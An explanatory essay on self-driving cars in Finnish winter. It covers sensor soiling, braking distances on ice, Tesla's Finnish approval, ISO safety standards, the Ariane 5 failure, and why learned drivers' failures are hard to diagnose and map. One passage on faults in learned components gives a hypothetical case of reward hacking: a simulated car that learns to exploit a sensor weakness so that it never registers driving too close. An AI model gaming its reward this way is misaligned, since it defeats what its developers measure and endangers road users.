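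Steven Waslander, who leads research on winter driving at the University of Toronto, says in AutoTrader.ca's *AI is pushing autonomous driving tech to new heights* (2025) that filtering out most of the precipitation lets a self-driving car perform almost as well in snow as in regular conditions, though it takes training. The CADC result fits that view. But a filter can mistake a distant pedestrian for snow, because the pedestrian may return only a few scattered points. *LIORNet* (2026) describes a filter with an added check based on the lidar's height and the maximum distance at which it should be able to sense snowflakes. Isolated points beyond that distance are more likely to belong to a real object.

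### Snow and slush on the sensors

A snowflake in the air blocks a small part of the camera's view for a moment, while slush on the lens blocks it until the slush is removed. Extra recordings can be used to train software to detect a blocked lens and slow the car down, but they cannot restore the blocked view. That requires a wiper, a heater or a washer to clear the lens, or another sensor with a clear view.

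Carmakers have known about this for a long time. Claims Journal's *Robot Cars Succumb to Snow Blindness as Driving Lanes Disappear* (2016) describes how Volvo's engineers tried several positions for the radar on the front of a car before putting it behind the windscreen, where the wipers could clear away ice and snow. In 2019 Denver's transit agency tested a driverless shuttle whose sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain, disrupting the service, according to Physics Today's *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (2019). Newer sensors may cope better, but any sensor on the outside of a car still has to stay clean.

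Using several types of sensor helps because they have different weaknesses. Radar waves pass through falling snow with little loss, and lidar works in the dark. A second sensor is less useful if the same spray of slush covers both, so it also matters where the sensors are mounted and how the car cleans them.

Lautier points out in *Le FSD de Tesla arrive en Finlande* that Tesla's system in Finland relies entirely on cameras, without lidar. Wipers clean the glass in front of the forward-facing cameras, but not the side and rear cameras. A driver looking through a clean windscreen may not realise that the car can no longer detect a vehicle coming up behind it. The car would have to warn the driver in time, and US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's system does so when visibility is poor.

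### Hidden lane markings and ploughed banks

Snow can cover lane markings for weeks in northern Finland. Drivers then steer by the wheel tracks, the edges of the ploughed surface and the marker poles along the verge. Software that needs painted lines would be of little use there, but Traficom says that Tesla's system can operate without identifying them. A model trained end to end can learn to follow wheel tracks as human drivers do if its training recordings contain enough examples. More data can therefore largely fix the problem of hidden markings.

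Another solution is a detailed map, which contains the positions of lanes that the car cannot see. The car first has to locate itself on the map by matching lidar points to kerbs, walls and poles. A snowbank hides the kerb and adds a solid surface perhaps a metre from it. If the software mistakes the snowbank for the kerb, it will calculate the wrong position for the car.

Even a car that knows its exact position can have trouble after snow, because the map no longer describes the usable road. Suppose a street is 7 m wide between the kerbs and a plough has left a bank of snow 1 m wide on each side. Two cars, each 2.1 m wide with their mirrors, need 4.2 m of the remaining 5 m. That leaves 80 cm for the gap between them and the gaps on either side, so one driver will probably wait for the other. If the plough has instead left a single 2 m bank on one side, the mapped centre line is 1 m from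 the middle of the usable road.

A system can learn to recognise snowbanks from winter recordings. But snowbanks grow and move after every snowfall, so a map made in autumn will soon be out of date. The developer must either keep updating the map or design the software to rely on its sensors when their readings don't match the map.

### Darkness and low sun

In late December Helsinki gets just under six hours of daylight, and in northern Lapland the sun stays below the horizon for weeks. Darkness is probably the easiest of winter's changes to cover with more data, as Xu's experiment with night images suggests. Data from Californian nights should help a system drive on Finnish ones, though it contains few scenes of headlights lighting up falling snow.

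The remaining daylight is also a problem because at noon in late December the sun over Helsinki is only about six degrees above the horizon and can shine straight into a forward-facing camera. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes recordings that deliberately include driving towards the sun, ice on the glass, dirty windscreens and moving wipers. A model trained on such recordings can learn to cope with partial glare. When the sun washes out the whole image, the car needs another sensor or has to slow down.

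### Other drivers

People drive differently on snow, so a system also has to predict different behaviour. On a narrow road where traffic has worn a single pair of tracks, drivers in both directions may keep to the middle and move aside only when they meet. A model trained in California might mistake an approaching car for one that has lost control, and brake hard on a slippery road. Pedestrians may also walk in the road because nobody has cleared the pavement.

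This is concept shift, because the same position and speed of another car now mean something different. To correct it, a fleet would have to record people meeting, overtaking and giving way in real Finnish winter traffic. Adding artificial snow to Californian images cannot correct it.

### How much winter data is public?

Researchers outside the companies have few sensor recordings of driving in snow. When Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues presented CADC in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), they knew of no other dataset that combined cameras, lidar and labelled objects in snow. At the time, neither nuScenes nor Waymo's public dataset included sequences with snow.

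The Waterloo and Toronto teams recorded CADC with the Autonomoose, a Lincoln saloon fitted with eight cameras and a lidar. They drove it for more than 1,000 km over two winters, according to University of Toronto Engineering, and about 33 km of that was in harsh, snowy conditions. The published dataset has 7,000 labelled frames from 75 drives, taken 0.3 seconds apart, which amounts to about 35 minutes of driving.

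The frames also come from only three days, in March 2018 and February 2019. Successive frames show nearly the same street, so 7,000 of them vary much less than 7,000 images from separate places would. A detector can learn from them what snow looks like on parked cars in Waterloo, but much less about wet snow at dusk, hard frost or a rural road in Lapland.

The teams hoped other researchers would use CADC to find and correct failures. In *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter*, Caldwell quotes Czarnecki, who led the Waterloo team, as warning that in snow "a self-driving car might miss a vehicle, might miss a pedestrian". This warning is about possible failures and does not include a measured failure rate.

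Some public data comes from the Nordic countries. *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time* (2024) uses the DENSE dataset, whose makers drove 10,000 km through Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. Its 13,770 labelled samples cover clear weather, rain, fog and snow. Companies with large fleets have far more recordings, but outsiders can't check how many show the conditions of a Finnish winter.

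### Braking and steering on ice

More data is least able to help with grip, because no amount of training changes how far a car slides. To stop, a car has to lose its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The tyres can supply a braking force of at most μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ, the friction coefficient, measures how well the tyres grip the road. Over a distance d, this force removes energy equal to μmgd. Setting the two amounts equal gives

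d = v² / (2μg)

The mass cancels out. Rough values of μ are 0.7 for dry asphalt, 0.3 for packed snow and 0.1 for slippery ice, though they vary with tyres and temperature. Traficom gives 60 to 100 km/h as the usual range of speed limits on Finnish highways. Within that range, the braking distances are as follows:

| Speed | Dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) | Packed snow (μ = 0.3) | Ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
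| 60 km/h | 20 m | 47 m | 142 m |
| 80 km/h | 36 m | 84 m | 252 m |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 131 m | 393 m |

The car also travels some distance before the brakes act. At 80 km/h, reacting half a second sooner saves 11 m, which is nearly a third of the braking distance on dry asphalt but only 4% of the distance on ice. A computer's fast reactions are therefore a smaller advantage on ice. Slowing down beforehand shortens the stop much more. A car on ice would have to be travelling at 30 km/h to brake within 36 m, the distance it needs at 80 km/h on dry asphalt.

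Fast reactions still matter once a car begins to slide. Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions* notes that slippery roads leave less time for a correction and that the response has to match the grip precisely. Stability control, which ordinary cars already have, brakes individual wheels to counter a skid, but it cannot increase the grip available from the road.

The same limit applies in bends. On a flat road, a car can hold a bend of radius r at speeds up to the square root of μgr. For a radius of 150 m, that is about 116 km/h on dry asphalt and 44 km/h on ice. A planner that learned a comfortable speed for the bend in summer may choose a path in winter that the tyres cannot follow. According to Traficom, Tesla's manual already says that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves. Traficom also looked closely at overtaking on two-way roads where bends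 and hills block the view.

Darkness makes the problem worse. Suppose a camera can recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes from 70 m away. At 80 km/h, a car that reacts within a second can stop in 58 m on dry asphalt but needs 106 m on packed snow.

A model that imitates human drivers will slow down in snow if the people in its recordings did. But those drivers chose their speed partly using information a camera does not record, such as the feel of the steering, a weather forecast or a light test of the brakes. Their tyres also varied. Many Finns use studded tyres, which grip ice better than other winter tyres, so a model trained on a mixture of cars may learn a speed that is too high for some of them.

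Tyres also affect how much gap a car needs to the one in front. Suppose two cars brake from 80 km/h on ice, and studs give the leading car a μ of 0.2 while the one behind has 0.1. The first stops in 126 m and the second in 252 m. A two-second gap is only 44 m, so the second car will hit the first even if it reacts instantly. The behaviour of other traffic is therefore a poor guide to what a car's own tyres can do.

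### Trials in Finland

Finnish engineers have tested automated cars on snow since at least 2017, when the state research institute VTT drove its car Martti at about 40 km/h on a snow-covered road in Lapland. The drive showed that an automated car can drive without visible lane markings. The low speed also mattered, because braking from 40 km/h takes a quarter of the distance needed at 80 km/h.

In 2022 the Finnish company Sensible 4 ran a pilot in the city of Tampere that it says totaled 560 hours. That is long enough to find problems that occur every few hours or days, but much too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. The results also come from the company selling the technology.

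ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in harsh weather, dealt more directly with the choice of speed. Its tests at Muonio, in Lapland, in January 2025 included software for estimating grip and visibility. With both estimates, a car can use the braking formula to calculate the highest speed from which it can stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 80 m ahead and μ is 0.15, that speed is 55 km/h, before allowing for reaction time.

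Grip is hard to estimate, though. A car can measure it directly only when the tyres begin to slip, for example under hard braking, and by then it may be travelling too fast. A camera can cover the road ahead, but the system may mistake ice for water. If the estimator in the example gives 0.3 instead of the true 0.15, the car will treat 78 km/h as safe and need 160 m to stop, twice the distance it can see. Because overestimates of grip are the dangerous errors, a developer would need to know how often they occur on ice and how large they are, not just the estimator's average error.

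### Waymo's approach to snow

Waymo had tested its cars in Michigan and New York State by May 2025, when AutoTrader.ca reported that the company had no firm plans to launch farther north soon. It has since brought its cars to Denver, where it regularly snows in winter.

Waymo's mix of cameras, lidar and radar should help when one type of sensor works badly. But with no driver to take over, a car that loses its grip or its view of the road has to slow down or find a safe place to stop, and ploughed snow may block the shoulder.

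A robotaxi operator can also avoid the worst conditions, such as heavy snow, by suspending its service. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a low crash rate in a snowy city may come almost entirely from driving on clear roads. Judging how well the cars drive in winter would require the miles they drove on snow and ice without a human driver, the crashes on those miles, and the hours when the operator kept the fleet off the road.

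### Tesla's system before its first Finnish winter

When Traficom approved Tesla Assisted Driving in November 2026, its expert Jukka Juhola said that the system's design and assessment had properly accounted for winter conditions, as translated in Tesla Mag's *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla* (2026). Besides the warning about covered cameras, he said that unusually complex traffic could limit the system.

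Before the approval, Tesla's own drivers tried the system in Finland for several years under test permits. In June, Traficom also cited tests and experience from other markets in which the cars had managed difficult weather. This is better evidence than a demonstration in California would be, but neither statement gives a failure rate for snow or ice, or the number of times a test driver had to intervene.

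Traficom's assessment also considered what happens when a car suddenly loses stability on a slippery road at higher speeds. The driver of a Tesla may have both hands off the wheel. To take over, the driver has to put them on a wheel that may be turning, while still watching the road. At 80 km/h the car covers 22 m in each second this takes. According to Lautier, Traficom advises drivers to keep their hands on the wheel when they reach an icy patch. That removes the delay if the driver sees the ice in time, but people also have trouble seeing a thin layer of ice on dark asphalt.

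Tesla has also reduced how far drivers can let the system exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so driving at the old maximum multiplied it by 2.25, and driving at the new one multiplies it by 1.21. On ice in an 80 km/h zone, a car at the new maximum needs about 305 m to stop, compared with 252 m at the speed limit. Even the speed limit may be much too fast for the conditions, and the driver remains responsible for noticing that.

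Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving* reports that Juhola told Reuters Traficom had wanted drivers to be able to use the system before the really harsh conditions arrived. Some practice on clear roads should help drivers recognise the system's mistakes. It could also make them trust the system too much when the first snow falls, because several weeks of smooth driving in November are weak evidence of how the system will perform in January.

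On the day of the announcement, Tesla said only that the rollout would begin soon, so Finnish owners had no winter results to report. Juhola put the number of compatible cars at between 8,000 and 9,000, about 0.3% of the country's vehicles. The approval is national. Supporters had hoped that the European committee that could extend it to the whole Union would vote in July or October, but it did not, and its next opportunity was in December, according to Dagens PS's *Ett steg närmre självkörande Tesla i EU*. A positive vote needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the Union's population, and the eleven countries that had approved the system had 15.5%.

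Lautier argues that if the system gets through a Helsinki winter without incident, Tesla will have an argument that France and other hesitant countries will find hard to counter. The strength of that argument depends on how people use the system. Owners may switch it off on the worst days, or it may become unavailable when slush covers its cameras. Either would improve the crash record without the software driving any better on snow. A useful count would include the distance driven on snowy and icy roads with the system on, the interventions on those roads, and the trips on which drivers turned it off or could not turn it on.

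## How does the failure of a learned driver differ from the failure of ordinary software?

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a snowy street. A chip in the radar may have burnt out, a programmer may have made a mistake in the braking code, or a neural network may have failed to recognise a person against the snow. Engineers have decades of experience with faulty chips and code. But a neural network usually contains no faulty instruction for an engineer to find, and repairing it can change how the car behaves in situations unrelated to snow.

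### Random and systematic faults

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard's vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), names two kinds of failure, random hardware failures and systematic failures, whose risks grow as vehicles become more complex and contain more software. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide from the engineering-software company Ansys, explains that a random hardware failure can occur at any time in a part's life, but that engineers can predict the rate of these failures reasonably well because they follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, and engineers prevent it by changing the design or the production process.

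Chip failures and software faults call for different protection. A chip that fails at a rate of 100 per billion hours has about a one in a thousand chance of failing over 10,000 hours of driving. If the car has two such chips, either of which can do the job, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in that time is about one in a million. A second copy of a faulty program gives no such protection, because both copies receive the same input and make the same mistake.

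Software does not wear out. It is "pure design" (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000, *Software Reliability and Dependability*), so its failures always come from systematic faults, which produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. ISO 26262 therefore relies on disciplined development, in which engineers write down what the software must do, design it, review it and test each part against its requirements. The software part of the standard lists 75 techniques for this, and recommends them more or less strongly depending on how dangerous a failure would be (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*).

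A trained network is also software, so its mistakes count as systematic failures. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

### Is a neural network random?

Once training has finished and the developer has fixed the settings, a neural network will normally produce the same output each time it receives the same image. The common description of ordinary software as deterministic and neural networks as probabilistic is therefore too simple. The trained network is a long list of multiplications and additions with a few simple operations in between, and an output such as "pedestrian, 0.93" is the result of that arithmetic, with no chance involved.

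A learned driver usually responds the same way to the same input, but there are exceptions. Computers round off numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. A processor that does thousands of additions in parallel may not always do them in the same order, and the tiny difference can occasionally change a close decision. Some planners also sample possible paths at random. Developers can usually remove both effects when they need to reproduce a failure. A network that adapts while the car drives, like the one tested in Singapore, is a larger exception because its settings change.

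On the road, however, the network almost never receives the same input twice, because the light changes, parked cars move and sensor noise varies. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior adviser to the US road safety agency, notes that the time of day can greatly change how a self-driving car handles a given piece of road, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. The car's driving therefore looks random to the passenger, even if the network is deterministic.

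Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs. If a program fails once on a particular input, counting its internal state and timing as part of that input, it will always fail on that input until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows what all the future inputs will be, or which untried ones would cause a failure. Anyone who did know could use that information to fix the fault.

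In symbols, let F be the set of inputs on which the software fails, and Q the operating distribution. Then

probability of failure = Q(F), the probability that an input drawn from Q lies in F

F changes only if someone changes the software. The probability of failure comes from Q, and from not knowing F. This applies to both a braking program and a pedestrian detector, and it is why *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the usual distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading". *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes how engineers apply the idea by treating each run of a program as a trial with a fixed chance of success, and credits this approach with helping to assess the protection software of British nuclear power plants.

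The formula also shows how distribution shift can affect ordinary software. If Q changes, the probability of failure can rise from nearly zero to nearly one without any change to the code. This is roughly what happened to the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. An inquiry led by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the fault to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

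One part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. It served no purpose after the rocket lifted off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. More than ten years earlier, engineers had chosen to leave it running so that they could quickly restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. They had used the feature once, in 1989.

The software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored the value as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory from Ariane 4 and had a considerably higher horizontal velocity, so the value was too large and the conversion caused an error.

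The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that hardware had failed at random and the backup would take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same data, so it had already shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer treated as real flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore off the boosters.

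In the formula, F contained every flight on which horizontal bias exceeded 32,767 during those 40 seconds. Ariane 4's trajectories stayed outside F, so its good record provided no evidence about this fault. Ariane 5's planned trajectory was inside F. More Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the fault, just as more test images from California do not measure performance in Finnish snow.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload to below 80%, and partly because they believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated signals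 would have exposed the problem.

### Looking for the faulty line

Lions's board began work on 13 June and signed its report on 19 July. It had flight data and two units recovered from the debris. One unit's memory showed exactly what had happened, the code was consistent with that account, and simulations reproduced the failure.

When a network misses a pedestrian in snow, investigators with a full recording can reproduce this failure too, by feeding in the same images. They may find that the network gave the pedestrian a score of 0.31, below the 0.5 needed to report her. They can edit the image to remove the snow from her coat and see whether the score rises. But if they check the calculation step by step, they will find every multiplication correct. The miss comes from the combined effect of millions of settings, most of which also help to detect other pedestrians.

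The closest equivalent to the unprotected conversion may be a shortage of training images that show people in snow. Investigators can test that explanation by adding such images and retraining the network. If it then detects the pedestrian, the explanation becomes more plausible, though the extra training might have helped for some other reason.

Salay and colleagues argue that a learned component can have identifiable faults in its training data, layout or learning algorithm. For example, a developer might penalise a simulated car for driving too close to others, but training might produce a car that exploits a weakness in its sensors so that it never measures how close it is. An engineer can correct this fault in the reward. IEEE Spectrum reports that in March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that used the dimensions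 of a normal bus to estimate where the back of the bus would be. According to the same article, the cause of phantom braking, in which cars brake hard for no obvious reason, remained unknown even though two Tesla models had drawn 758 complaints about it by May 2022.

Failures of learned systems and ordinary software differ in degree in how hard they are to diagnose. Some failures of learned systems have a clear explanation, and some ordinary bugs take years to find. Even for Ariane, Lions did not blame the conversion alone, because the rule that shut down the processor made the error fatal. But what engineers can expect to find differs in kind. In ordinary code, some instruction or combination of instructions normally contradicts what the designers intended. A network's designers have no intended values for its individual settings, so no setting can be wrong in that way.

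### What is the specification of a pedestrian?

Finding a fault also requires a specification of what the software should have done. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes each component has one, and that engineers can trace it from the hazard down to the code. A training set cannot replace a specification because it contains only examples, and doesn't give the correct answer for cases it leaves out.

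Some functions are inherently hard to specify. "Detect every pedestrian" is a good requirement, but it doesn't specify how to recognise one. A pedestrian may be a child on a kick-sled, an adult behind a snowbank with only a hat showing, or someone bent over to fix a bicycle. Rules can capture part of the idea. Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting any supposed pedestrian over nine feet tall, which would remove some false alarms but wouldn't help find the person behind the snowbank.

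The Ariane specification was also incomplete, but engineers could have fixed the omission that mattered by adding the new trajectory, which they already had. No comparable document would complete the definition of a pedestrian. This difference in kind comes from the task, so it would remain even if a programmer wrote the detector by hand. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest that the standard could require ordinary programming for functions that people can fully specify, and allow learning, with partial specifications, for the rest.

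### Repairs that change other behaviour

A simple repair to the Ariane code would have been to cap the value at 32,767. This would probably have saved the flight, since nothing needed the value after lift-off. An engineer can see by reading the code that the cap changes only values above the limit, and that its only other effect is the processor time the extra check takes.

Retraining a network is different because the same settings contribute to its response to many images. Let f(b) be the network's score for some image b, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which retraining changes setting i. For small changes,

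change in f(b) ≈ the sum over all settings of Δᵢ × (how strongly f(b) depends on setting i)

Retraining a learned driver to improve its score for pedestrians in snow can also change its score for a motorcyclist in heavy rain. The motorcyclist's score will stay the same only if the retraining changes none of the settings that affect it, or if the effects of the changes cancel out. The developer chose the changes to improve the score for pedestrians, so there's no particular reason to expect either.

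An overall score can hide new failures. If the old network fails on 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails on 60, the new version looks 40% better. But it may have fixed 70 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones, which might include the motorcyclist. The loss of something that used to work is called a regression. In Mallak and Maalouf's experiments, for example, the network did worse on snowy country roads after they added city streets to its training.

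Developers can run every new version on all the scenes that earlier versions handled correctly. This is worth doing, but it only finds regressions in recorded scenes. They can also freeze most of the network and train only a small part. This limits how much can change, but doesn't show that those changes are harmless. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different network even from the same data, because it can settle on any of several solutions. These may behave similarly in tests but have very different internal settings, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

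Repairs to ordinary programs also go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and make the software worse without limit. In their view, confidence in a repair seems to come only from running the program for a long time without a failure. The risk of a bad repair therefore differs only in degree between ordinary software and a learned driver. But engineers can often prove that a change to well-organised code leaves a particular function untouched. They have no practical equivalent of that proof for a large network after retraining, and I don't expect a larger test set to provide one.

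### Small changes and confident mistakes

Ordinary software shares a weakness that critics often point out in neural networks, whose answers can change completely after a slight change to an image. The Ariane conversion worked at 32,767 and failed at 32,768. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini explain that digital systems in general respond discontinuously to their inputs, so engineers can't assume that a program that works at two nearby values will also work between them.

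A network's internal score usually changes smoothly with its input, but it can change very steeply. A high-definition colour image contains about 6.2 million numbers. Suppose a tiny adjustment to each one moves the score by a millionth. If the adjustments are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.0025. If someone chooses them so that they all push the score the same way, it moves by 6.2. Falling snow is somewhere between the two, because it isn't chosen to move the score but does change large areas of the image in a similar way.

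Engineers can find the thresholds in ordinary software more easily than those in a learned driver. In a program, they can list the comparisons and number formats and test values on either side of each limit. A network's thresholds depend on millions of pixel values at once, and none of them corresponds to a label such as "horizontal bias".

The same score produces the network's stated confidence. A common formula is

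confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the score. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 4 gives 98%, and a score of −4 gives 2%. The formula contains nothing that measures how closely the image resembles the training data. If snow pushes a pedestrian's score down to −4, the network will report a 2% chance of a pedestrian, exactly as it would for an empty road. Developers can adjust the confidence so that it matches the actual error rate on test images, but the match may not survive a change of conditions.

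In the Cruise crash, according to IEEE Spectrum, the lidar correctly detected the bus, but the model rejected the lidar data. The crash shows how a wrong estimate can override a correct measurement. Confidence scores are often informative in familiar conditions, so the article's conclusion that such models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough is too strong.

Ordinary programs also give wrong answers without warning, and most give no confidence figure. Ariane's flight computer, for example, acted on a diagnostic pattern as if it were real data. A network's confidence figure is extra information, and it does harm mainly when engineers design the rest of the car to rely on it in conditions where nobody has checked it.

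### The same weakness in every car

A fleet usually runs one version of the software, so every car has the same weaknesses. Ordinary code has the same problem, as Ariane's two identical units showed. When a single event or root cause makes several elements fail, ISO calls it a common cause failure. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors. If both are wrong by a similar amount, the comparison does not reveal the error.

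Unlike human drivers, cars that share a network can all make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging an icy bend on a given morning, about ten will misjudge it, and rarely more than twenty. If 1,000 identical cars all misjudge the bend on the 1% of mornings when the ice has a certain appearance, the long-run average is still ten per morning, but the fleet's record looks perfect until the first morning when every car fails. A shared network also has an advantage, because one successful repair corrects every car.

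To reduce shared weaknesses within a single car, Salay and colleagues recommend using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets. The benefit depends on whether the detectors fail in different conditions. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases. But if all the misses happen in snow, which accounts for 2% of cases, each detector misses half the pedestrians there. Even if their misses within snow are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in 2% × 50% × 50%, or 0.5%, of all cases, which is 50 times as often.

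Specialists at a week-long seminar still considered it an open question whether combining several unreliable learned components makes a reliable system, according to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). They also cautioned against calling components diverse without proof that they are sufficiently dissimilar.

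### How much do large conventional programs share?

Many of these difficulties were familiar to software engineers long before cars had neural networks. In 2000 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that systems no single person could claim to understand completely were common, and that good performance in one context usually gives no basis for claiming good performance in a similar one. Their 1993 paper cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. One computer would probably never encounter such a fault, but 10,000 computers running continuously would encounter it about twice a year.

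Salay and colleagues go further and argue that the failures are of the same type. A faulty program and a faulty network both produce an incorrect output for some input, so existing methods for analysing how a failure would affect the car still apply. This seems right for the car as a whole, because brakes that don't engage are just as dangerous to a pedestrian whether the mistake came from a programmer or a training algorithm.

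In a seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues, participants in one discussion concluded that using learning for individual components should not radically change the practice of system safety. Participants in another noted that engineers have fault models for hardware and ordinary software, so they know what can go wrong and therefore what to test and control. Engineers have no such theory for learned models, which makes it harder to decide how much to trust one. The participants in the second discussion thought this limits learned models to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept, but driverless cars already depend on them for much more than that.

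Some of the techniques in ISO 26262 work unchanged on a network, such as injecting faults to see what happens. Others need adapting, because a reviewer cannot walk through a network line by line, and some, such as rules about variable names, do not apply. In making this assessment, Salay and colleagues assumed that networks would be separate components joined by ordinary code. They advised against encouraging end-to-end systems, whose internal structure can change arbitrarily after retraining.

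The industry has moved towards end-to-end training, but some systems still have ordinary code around the learned driver, such as Waymo's separate validation layer. Engineers can also write a rule that caps the car's speed according to visibility and grip, specify it completely and check it as they would any other software. The rule will work as intended as long as the estimates of visibility and grip are right. But those estimates may also come from a neural network, which could get them wrong in a new kind of snow.

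## Why can the limits of a learned driver not be mapped in advance?

Engineers can calculate some of a car's limits before it drives. The braking formula gives the combinations of speed, grip and visibility at which a car can stop in time. A car that sees 70 m ahead and reacts within a second needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.53 at 80 km/h, 0.27 at 60 km/h and 0.11 at 40 km/h. The required friction rises smoothly with speed, so if 80 km/h is too fast for the conditions, any higher speed is too.

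No formula predicts whether a neural network will recognise a pedestrian in snow. Engineers have to look for its limits by testing, but they can test only a tiny fraction of the conditions a car may meet.

### The shape of the failure boundary

Suppose a list of numbers, c, describes the conditions of a drive, such as the snowfall, the light and the car's speed. Let r(c) be the probability that the system fails in those conditions, and let t be the highest probability of failure that people will tolerate. The system is too unreliable wherever

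r(c) > t

and the failure boundary is the edge of this region. If only the fog varies, the boundary may be a single value. If two conditions vary, it is usually a curve, and if twenty vary, it is a surface with nineteen dimensions.

The braking boundary is easy to map because worse conditions never turn a failure into a success. This property, called monotonicity, saves a lot of testing because one failure rules out every worse combination of conditions. A learned detector may lack this property. Its reliability depends largely on its training data, which can cover two conditions well and miss the one between them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a system trained on dry days and rainy days. After the rain stops, the road is damp but has no puddles, and the system may treat it as completely dry or wet.

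Unusual combinations of ordinary things can also cause failures. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop for both, but it should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, and wait for the worker to turn the sign round. The training data surely include people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not in this arrangement.

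Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data left out rain and construction zones. A map of the system's reliability by rainfall and daylight would not have shown this, because it would not have included clothing colour.

The boundary also depends on what the car is doing. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests how much sensor noise a driving model can tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them.

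### Too many combinations to test

Adding a condition, such as the colour of people's coats, makes the map more accurate but also much larger. If engineers describe driving with 20 factors and divide each factor into 5 levels, the number of combinations is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625, or about 9.5 × 10¹³

A simulator that ran 1,000 tests a second would need about 3,000 years to test each combination once. One test per combination would be too few to measure a small probability of failure.

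Many of the combinations, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, never occur. But even if 99.9% of them were impossible, about 95 billion would remain.

Engineers need far fewer tests if they cover every combination of levels for each pair of factors, rather than for all twenty factors together. There are 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations, which makes 4,750 in total. Each test covers 190 of these, so fewer than 100 well-chosen tests can include them all. These tests have a good chance of finding a failure that depends only on darkness and a certain season, like the worst ones in Mallak and Maalouf's experiments, but they could easily miss one that depends on darkness, wet snow and a pedestrian in a pale coat together.

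### Triggering conditions and the four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard that deals most directly with this problem. It covers hazards caused by a poor specification or a component's limited performance.

A weakness of this kind does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes the weakness cause hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of a detector that misses an object. The triggering condition includes the object and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

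Missing an object in a single image is often harmless, because the car can brake harder a moment later. If a detector examines ten images a second, a car at 80 km/h travels about 2 m during one miss, but 44 m during twenty in a row. Engineers therefore have to look for conditions that cause long runs of misses as well as those that cause many misses overall.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also distinguish conditions that cause an error from those that make it more dangerous. Their example of the second kind is road friction, which does not affect the camera's image. Ice that the camera cannot see will not make the detector miss a pedestrian, but it leaves much less room to recover from a miss. A map of the detector's failures would therefore leave out some of the conditions that make the car dangerous.

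ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows it:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a dry motorway that the developer has tested thoroughly | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera, as tests have shown |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested type of lorry that the system would handle correctly | Area 3: a colour of coat that hides pedestrians, which nobody has tested |

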